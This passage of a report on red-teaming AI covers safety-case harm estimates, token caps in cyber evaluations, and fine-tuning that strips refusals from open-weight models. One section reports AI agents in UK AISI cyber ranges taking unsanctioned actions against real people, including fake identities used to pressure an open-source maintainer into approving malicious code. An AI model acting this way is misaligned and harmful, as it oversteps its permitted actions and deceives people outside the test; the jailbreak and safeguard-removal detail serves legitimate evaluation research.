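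Replacing the crowd with a stronger team is usually cheaper, as in Redwood Research's example of 100 contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. This works if the team would find whatever the luckiest lone attacker might find, which takes variety as well as skill. Five experts who all learned the same methods may overlook an odd trick that an amateur stumbles on. Clymer and colleagues recommend a diverse team for this reason, and suggest adding the public through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they report.

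The 64% also assumes that the attackers succeed or fail independently. At the other extreme, if all fifty relied on the same jailbreak, with a 2% chance of working, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success would be only 2%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so a developer can work with that number for a crime such as fraud, where the damage adds up. The chance of at least one success matters more when a single attack would be catastrophic, and that chance depends on whether attackers share their methods.

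### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues go further than the other work covered so far by converting hours of red teaming into an estimate of harm per year. The result is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. It covers novices who each spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

The developer starts with the testers' curves, including the penalties for bans, and combines them into a smooth trend. This gives E(r), the time an attacker would need to get r harmful requests past the safeguards. Next, experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success would grow with time if the assistant had no safeguards. If an attacker can make use of Q answers a day, then r answers take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The attacker reaches the same chance of success,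 only later:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here p_with(t) and p_without(t) are the chances of success after t days, with and without safeguards. The last step brings in the attackers' patience. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers keep going before they stop. The expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

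The developer calculates this for the safeguarded assistant and for a world without the assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

In a simplified example, an attacker needs 90 answers from the assistant, can use three a day, and has a 10% chance of success after getting them all. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. The red team's results imply that getting past the safeguards would take another 60 days, for a total of 90 days. Suppose 20 people a year attempt the attack, 40% of them would keep going for 30 days, and 10% would keep going for 90. Ignoring anything they could do without the assistant, the safeguards cut the expected number of successful attacks from 0.8 to 0.2 a year.

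The weakest step is the estimate of how long attackers persist. The developer can measure the 60 days and repeat the measurement with better testers. The 10% comes from a survey of experts, who have few cases to go on. If the true figure is 30%, the safeguards reduce the expected number of attacks only to 0.6, removing a quarter of the risk instead of three quarters, and more red teaming would not reveal the mistake. Errors in the number of attempts or the damage per attack are just as likely, but they change the risk with and without safeguards by the same proportion, so the developer would still know what share of the risk its safeguards remove, though not whether the total is below the threshold.

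Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An assistant that helped someone plan a deadlier attack would increase D instead, and the red team's curves wouldn't show the increase.

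The model is more useful for deciding how quickly a developer has to react. In a simulation with example values, a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because the modeled attacks require weeks of work and many answers. A developer that promises to fix such problems within one month would therefore have time to spare. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few answers, since the damage could be done before the developer noticed the jailbreak.

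### A limit on realism

A test can also give AI agents too many resources, as UK AISI found in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet, to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and the testers had switched off the developers' filters. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

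In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Its security team noticed the problem on July 28, when data began leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

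The testers had opened the connection for the agents, so the agents hadn't broken out of their test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which describes social engineering, or tricking people into helping, as "a recognised component of cyber tradecraft". A criminal would certainly consider it, so forbidding it makes the test safer but the simulated attacker less realistic.

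UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation activity could resume. By then the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happen, and reassessed how it designs its tests. Trying to match an attacker's access had therefore left it unable to run some of its most important tests for about two months.

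Few people seem to dispute the new restrictions. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warning that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". In a follow-up on October 23, UK AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI responded to this incident, and to another at the testing firm Irregular, by promising to review its procedures for third-party testing. But if developers end up giving outside testers less access, those testers will need a larger budget of hours to match the same attacker.

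Evaluators can recover some realism without involving real people by adding a simulated maintainer to the range or by borrowing the "leg-up" from tests of banks. With a leg-up, testers would stop an agent when it sets out to deceive someone, give it whatever a successful deception would have gained, and record the help. They would then need a separate estimate of how often real maintainers fall for such a trick.

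## How much compute to allow the model under test

Evaluators testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack have to decide when to stop each attempt. Most set a cap on tokens, money, time or turns, where a turn is one action by the model and its result. A cap keeps the test affordable and makes models easier to compare. But an attacker can spend a whole budget on one target, so a cap that is too low hides abilities the attacker could use.

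### One long attempt or many short ones

Evaluators can use test-time compute in series or in parallel. In series, the model makes one long attempt as an agent, repeatedly using tools, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. In parallel, it makes several independent attempts, and the task usually counts as solved if any of them succeeds.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle in any attempt of a million tokens. Fifty such attempts give it a 99.5% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that breaking into a certain network takes about 20 million tokens even when everything goes well. Fifty attempts of a million tokens will all fail, but two attempts of 25 million tokens, which use the same total of 50 million, may both succeed.

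*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, examined two agent evaluations task by task and found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task stays within a fairly narrow range. A model that gets much less than that will rarely succeed, however often it restarts.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for UK AISI, compares how often six models would succeed if a fixed number of tokens per task were used for one long attempt or split equally among ten shorter ones.

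| Benchmark | Total tokens per task | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |

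Splitting the token budget across several attempts helped most on the two sets of questions that need no tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget was above about 23 million tokens, because shorter attempts ran out of tokens before making meaningful progress. Newer models gained less from splitting than older ones did.

However, extra compute can help less as a single attempt gets longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but after an early peak, each tenfold increase in budget added less than the one before. At large budgets, several parallel sessions beat one long one. A well-funded attacker would therefore probably run several long attempts, and a red team standing in for that attacker should do the same.

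Parallel attempts help only someone who can recognise the right answer. A hacker can tell which attempt worked, because the agent either gets into the network or doesn't. Someone who asks ten times how to make a poison may not know which answer is correct. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found this problem in ten models, which often produced a right answer in one of their attempts but failed to choose it.

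Feedback also helps within a long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised the score by 15.5 percentage points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points when it didn't. Evaluators should give the model only the feedback the attacker would have.

### Reading a capability curve

Evaluators can draw a capability curve by running each task with a high token cap and recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, instead of testing each budget separately. Suppose five runs are capped at 50 million tokens and three succeed, after 3, 12 and 40 million tokens. The success rate is then 20% at 3 million tokens, 40% at 12 million and 60% at 40 million. METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, points out that this shortcut assumes the agent works the same way whatever its budget. An agent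 that knows it has a day may choose a different plan from one that knows it has a week.

If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, since some of the runs that the cap cut off would have succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it is rising by comparing the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

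Growth is measured as the gain in a model's score, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 37% at 25 million tokens and 40% at 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. Anything below 1 point counts as weak growth. All ten models tested on UK AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, were still gaining more than that at 50 million tokens.

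A curve can flatten before the model reaches its limit if the test caps time or turns, or if the agent loses track of its earlier work. Models can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so McFadyen and colleagues had the model summarise its earlier steps whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. They used one simple agent throughout, and rebuilding it or retraining the model might have raised the whole curve.

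### The March 2026 study

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to use low token caps. Models got lost in long tasks, so extra tokens mostly cost money without producing more successes. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true of the newest models.

UK AISI and the testing firm Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical evaluations allow, while the older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

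In UK AISI's results, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. High scores therefore take many more tokens to measure. If each doubling adds 4 points, a model that scores 40% needs five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens, to reach 60%.

A single run was still cheap. UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Testing gets expensive because it takes many runs. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model. But even an OC1 attacker, with at most $1,000, could afford up to about a hundred such runs against a single target.

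The study covered only hacking, and its samples were large enough to show that success rises with tokens but too small to determine the exact rates. UK AISI also couldn't measure precisely how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them.

### Two hours or fourteen

UK AISI followed this up in mid-2026 with a broader study, *More compute, more capability*, which covers software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and medicine as well as hacking. It reports how the cap affects the time horizon, a popular measure of progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing successfully, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

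The best models on UK AISI's hacking tasks had an estimated 80% horizon of about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. A government deciding whether a model could help criminals might draw very different conclusions depending on the token cap.

The 14-hour estimate is the less certain of the two. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and that only six took eight hours or more. Unless UK AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted. The higher cap probably lengthens the horizon several times over, but the horizon could be 10 or 20 hours rather than 14.

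The cap also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. In February, UK AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released in the year before the later study, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months were 60% steeper, its doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

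The trend steepens because newer models gain more from the higher cap. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gains between generations come mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently from using fewer tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, also reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. Newer models may just keep gaining from extra tokens for longer. Either way, a cap that was high enough for last year's model can be too low for this year's.

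UK AISI knowingly kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its horizon estimates in May. Without it, the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, and results for different models would have been harder to compare. The cap is sensible for tracking progress but poorly suited to ruling out danger. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once the cap was removed.

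### Longer tasks need more tokens

Evaluators can get a rough idea of a suitable cap before they start, because the tokens a task needs grow with the time it takes a person. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, UK AISI plotted human time against the fewest tokens that any model had needed to succeed. The result is roughly a power law:

tokens ≈ k × (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

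A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if the exponent is 1, and about five times as many if it is 0.7.

One of UK AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. By extrapolation from that one case, a 100-hour attack would need between 93 million and 150 million tokens. A model capped at 50 million tokens would almost certainly fail to complete such an attack, and its failure would be weak evidence of what it can do.

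UK AISI also gives a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round numbers rise much faster than the fitted law. If an hour's work takes 5 million tokens and the exponent is 1, a 40-hour week takes 200 million, not billions. The caps in the original tests may have made the fitted law too flat, since a task that needs 500 million tokens can't show up as a success in runs that stop at 50 million. The law may therefore give too low a budget for week-long attacks.

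Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models use more compute than they once did. They may use more on the same task, or they may take on larger tasks. The power law concerns the second reason and suggests that evaluators should set caps in proportion to task length, because a uniform cap gives short tasks more compute than they need and cuts off long ones. The scatter around the trend is wide, so some tasks will need far more compute than the law predicts.

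### What a success costs

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. METR describes an equivalent measure, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker who retries until one succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average and so spends an average of c/p.

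UK AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the longer run costs $10 and cost is proportional to tokens, the shorter run costs $0.40.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | $8 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | $33 |

The $10 figure is an average that includes runs that ended early, so a full run of 50 million tokens may well cost more. If it cost $60, each success would cost $48 with the shorter run and $200 with the full run, so the shorter run would still be about four times cheaper.

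The lower cost per success doesn't make 2 million tokens the right budget for the test. The 5% could come about in two ways, which have opposite implications:

- The model might have a 5% chance on every task. Twenty-five short attempts, which cost as much as one long one, would then give it a 72% chance of solving any given task. Retrying would be much better than one long run with a 30% chance.
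- The model might always solve one task in twenty with 2 million tokens and never solve the others. With 50 million tokens, it might always solve six in twenty. For the five additional tasks, no number of short attempts would ever work, while a single long one would work for $10.

If the attacker's target resembles one of those five tasks, a test at the smaller compute budget would wrongly suggest that the model can't help. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by reporting results for each task as well as the average. Given Jorgensen and colleagues' findings on individual tasks, the second case is probably closer to the truth for long attacks.

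UK AISI expects cost per success to fall at first as the budget rises, because very short runs rarely succeed, and then to rise once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. Both its own results and Irregular's follow this pattern. UK AISI suggests setting the budget at the lowest point of the curve to avoid overspending. That would suit a criminal who wants as many cheap break-ins as possible, no matter where, but not a red team simulating an attacker with a particular target, who would willingly pay $33 instead of $8 to get in.

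In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) report that DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded in 76.1% of attempts at a set of hacking challenges with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. From their totals, each success cost about $0.34 under the lower cap and $0.48 under the higher one. (They report $1.03 and $1.45, three times as high, because they divide the cost of three runs by the number of challenges solved in an average run.) The additional successes under the higher cap cost about $1.50 each, which is more than four times the average under the lower cap but hardly enough to deter an attacker.

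These figures cover only the model's tokens. An attacker may also have to pay for servers, stolen accounts and people to supervise the agent, and those costs could easily exceed $33.

### Where extra tokens bought little

More compute doesn't always help. On HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points, and all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget. This is probably because a model can't check medical advice the way it can check a program by running it. McFadyen and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a good answer on HealthBench and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores rise a lot when a model gets ten attempts, but only if a grader picks out the best answer. Results may be similar for requests for advice on chemical weapons, but none of these studies tested them.

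The evidence on software is mixed. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt in November 2025 and saw only modest benefit beyond 5 million. In February 2026, it raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed (METR, 2026). These models date from the same month as the newer ones in the March study, so their age doesn't explain the different results.

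Part of the explanation may be that the comparisons start at different token budgets. UK AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software benchmarks by about 25%. But going from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points, and going from 7.3 million to 10 million on TerminalBench added 1.3. METR's comparisons began at 5 and 8 million tokens, when most of the gain may already have come. METR's measurements could also easily miss a moderate gain, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

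*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* also reports that performance plateaus as serial compute increases. However, it left out methods that compress an agent's earlier work, which UK AISI and Irregular both relied on to keep long runs going. The plateau may be partly due to agents running out of room in their context windows.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested how much a larger budget helps different models. They replayed finished runs of hacking challenges and counted a run as a failure if it had cost more than $0.80.

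| Model | Success with $0.80 cap | Full run | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0 |

Only the first two gains are clearly above zero. The last result is uninformative because DeepSeek v4 Pro's runs already had a cap of $0.75, so there was no higher spending to remove. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, since it solved more than nine in ten challenges under the lower cap. Harder challenges might have shown a larger gain.

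The study's defensive tasks, in which agents searched security logs to reconstruct a past attack, give better evidence against spending more. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The agent made more searches, but these often didn't help once it had missed the key piece of evidence.

A larger token budget also doesn't help when the model refuses. Claude Fable 5 refused on all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges and scored zero, which reflects its safeguards and not its ability. Long runs are therefore worthwhile only with a helpful-only model or with the filters off.

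Some models stop making progress before they use up their tokens. UK AISI gave several models up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. When a model stops at the same point in repeated runs with most of its budget left, evaluators have much stronger evidence that it can't do the task.

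### Choosing the cap

UK AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets". Evaluators would raise the cap until the model stops solving new tasks, and treat results from any smaller budget as incomplete. UK AISI's blog had not announced a figure by late October 2026, and a single figure for all models would soon be out of date because newer models can use more tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar check, in which METR runs each task six times under a cap and then looks at whether the model had enough tokens.

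A red team also needs to know how much its attacker can spend. Suppose the attacker has $1,000 for one target and tokens cost $0.20 per million ($10 for 50 million). If the model stops solving new tasks at 200 million tokens, a full run costs $40 and the attacker can afford 25, so the red team should give the model 25 attempts of that length at each target. If the model is still solving new tasks at 5 billion tokens, the red team can stop there, because that many tokens cost the attacker's full $1,000.

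Few evaluators can afford 5 billion tokens on every task in a suite. They can save the longest runs for the tasks that most resemble the attack they are worried about, and UK AISI is developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Evaluators should at least publish the curve of performance against compute up to the point where they stopped, along with the token cap, the number of attempts and the feedback the agent received.

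A token cap based on an attacker's budget also has to rise as tokens get cheaper. If the price halves, the same $1,000 buys twice as many tokens. In UK AISI's hypothetical example, using 25 times as many tokens raised success from 5% to 30%, so doubling the tokens would add about 5 percentage points if each doubling had the same effect.

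## How much effort to put into modifying the model

Besides giving a model more tokens, attackers can change its prompts, tools, weights and agent program, so a red team needs a budget for doing the same. The agent program is the software that runs the model in a loop, passing its commands to a computer and the results back to the model. Changing the weights usually means fine-tuning, which is training a finished model further on chosen examples or tasks.

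| Access | Prompts | Tools and agent program | Weights | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Yes | Yes, if the developer lets customers' software call the model | No | Filters, account bans and prices |
| Fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes | Within the provider's limits | The provider can screen the training data, refuse the job or add safety training of its own |
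| Open or stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | The attacker's own computers, data and skill |

With open weights, the attacker controls every part of further training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, lists the data, the objective, the learning rate and the number of training steps as things the attacker can choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models without being monitored.

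### What $36 bought in the Princeton study

Some modifications cost very little. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) measured how much a hacking agent improves with eight GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which cost under $36 to rent. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from 2024. The main benchmark was InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high-school students, with 54 exercises used for practice and 36 for the test. The simulated attacker had no stronger model and no outside information, and learned only whether each attempt had worked.

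The study compared five ways of improving the agent:

- retrying the task from the start;
- allowing more rounds of action before stopping the agent;
- prompt refinement, in which the model writes itself advice after each failure;
- self-training, which fine-tunes the model on its own successful practice runs;
- workflow refinement, in which the model rewrites the agent program and the attacker keeps the version that does best in practice.

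The best of these raised the success rate from 58% to about 81%, a gain of about 23 percentage points, or more than 40% in relative terms. This compares one attempt with many, since eight GPU-hours allow up to 33 plain retries or 15 rounds of prompt refinement.

The study's appendix gives the average number of tasks the agent failed after each change:

| Change | Attempts per task | Tasks failed, out of 36 |
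|---|---|---|
| None (20 rounds) | 1 | 16.2 |
| 30 rounds | 1 | 15.1 |
| Self-training, five passes over the data | 1 | 16.8 |
| Workflow refinement, two iterations | 1 | 13.2 |
| Plain retries | 10 | 7.0 |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 6.7 |

Retrying accounts for nearly all of the headline gain. Wei and colleagues rate prompt refinement as the riskiest change, but over ten attempts it solved only a fraction of a task more than plain retries. They also report that self-training helped, but these counts don't show that. Differences of about one task mean little, because a second estimate for the unmodified agent gives 15.1 failures instead of 16.2.

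InterCode CTF was also the easiest of the study's three benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of 40 harder challenges, the agent failed about 37 on a single attempt whether it had 20 rounds or 30. The $36 result is therefore mainly evidence about tasks the model could already solve some of the time.

### When earlier actions persist

An attacker can retry only if the target lets them start over. Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier actions, as a login page does when it locks an account after several wrong passwords. A program that the attacker has copied to their own computer is non-stateful, because they can reset it as often as they like.

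The study allows only one attempt against a stateful target, so the attacker has to use the budget for preparation. Adding rounds stopped helping at 40, which took 2.5 GPU-hours. Self-training took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours. Two iterations of workflow refinement cut failures from 16.2 to 13.2, a much smaller gain than the headline figure. Together with a final test, they cost about $25 at the study's prices.

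However, an attacker can partly get round this limit. Someone who learns what software a company runs can install a copy, practise on it, and then attack the real system once. The study assumes this kind of rehearsal for self-training and workflow refinement. A red team should therefore report both the first-attempt success rate against a live target and the success rate with retries against a copy.

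The study's 40% relative gain won't carry over to newer models. A gain that large is impossible when the starting success rate is above 71%, and GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the hacking challenges in Kassianik and colleagues' tests. Newer models also make fewer of the mistakes that simple changes can fix. In the Princeton study, allowing ten attempts nearly eliminated failures caused by badly formatted commands, with or without prompt refinement. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this Chinese open-weight model was more consistent than GLM-5.2 at reading its tools' output correctly and recovering from failed approaches. Models like this probably gain less from simple fixes and more from long runs.

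### OpenAI's simulated attacker

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, after testing what a well-funded attacker could do with the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. It assumes an attacker who knows machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data, and has a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars.

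A budget of $1 million to $10 million falls between the upper limits for OC3 and OC4 operations. At the Princeton study's prices, $1 million buys about 220,000 GPU-hours, roughly 28,000 times that study's budget. OpenAI didn't disclose what its training runs cost, so outsiders can't check whether its test matched the budget of the assumed attacker.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

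After the biology training, the model beat the human experts' score on one set of written questions about biological threats, where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. But it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open model at the time.

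The hacking training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every version of the model scored zero without hints. Removing refusals did not help because the original model never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful runs, added no more than four percentage points.

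Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching a copy of the software for flaws, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI's threshold for serious concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

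### Objections to the gpt-oss test

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why their result could be too low. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from more elaborate agent programs. They also didn't try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

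The comparison with other open models was also uneven, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than its rivals, which errs on the side of caution. A more serious problem is the reliance on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what attackers can already get. As the paper acknowledges, each developer in a series could truthfully report a small increase while the total became very large.

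David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, makes the common objection that all such tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. The gpt-oss test is still much better evidence than a refusal rate, though its result would be more convincing if an outside group had repeated the fine-tuning with a published budget.

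A similar test today would start with a much more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both fields, including the most cost-efficient one. If an open-weight model were that capable, it would cross the threshold before testers did any malicious fine-tuning.

### Tests of newer open models

The closest recent equivalent is Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's summary of the work, puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. That is slightly more than an OC1 attacker's budget and about a thousandth of the low end of OpenAI's assumed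 budget.

The same summary reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, built one in 56. The difference is too small to rank the two models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, and it ran the test too late to affect the decision to release it. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

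Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, removed security-related data from two stages of training and compared the result with a version trained on all the data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the benchmark, which gave the model three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

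This shows how much ability the data adds, but not how much an attacker would have to spend to restore it. The 90.5% roughly indicates what they might recover by fine-tuning on similar data. An attacker might not bother, because a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, already scored 85.7%, according to Moonshot. Moonshot justified the release partly by arguing that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is another argument from marginal risk, and it would allow open models to become steadily more dangerous as long as closed ones did too.

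### The 2023 estimate

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed published improvements to models, such as better prompts, tools and agent programs, and converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain. This gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the training compute it would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. Most of the improvements were worth more than five times the training compute, and some more than twenty times.

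This range, which UK AISI also cites, describes the models and methods of 2023. Developers now do much of this work themselves before release. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and complete long tasks, which helps explain why further hacking training added so little. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so a single multiplier can't describe both cases.

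No new general figure has replaced it. Researchers now measure the gain for a specific model and task and plot it against the money or compute spent, as Wei and colleagues did. Another 2023 finding, that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, is still useful for setting a budget. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be less than $1 million.

### A budget for weights that nobody can recall

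As Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, the developer of a hosted model can see how people use it and step in. Once the weights are public, attackers can keep training and retrying for years without the developer knowing. One person can also pay $1,200 to remove the refusals and post the result for others to download for free.

This also makes it hard to rely on defences meant to resist fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* argues that such defences erode under continued training, so a defence that survives a short test may fail against someone who trains for longer. It also sensibly counts an attack as successful only if the modified model complies with harmful requests and remains capable, because a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense is useless to the attacker.

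A test can't cover unlimited effort, but a developer can justify a limit by asking what else the attacker could do with the money. OpenAI assumed an attacker who could afford extensive fine-tuning but couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could do that wouldn't need the release, so the cost of building or obtaining an equally capable model elsewhere is a natural upper limit for the modification budget. If an equally dangerous open model already exists, that limit is close to zero, so developers should also report the absolute level of danger.

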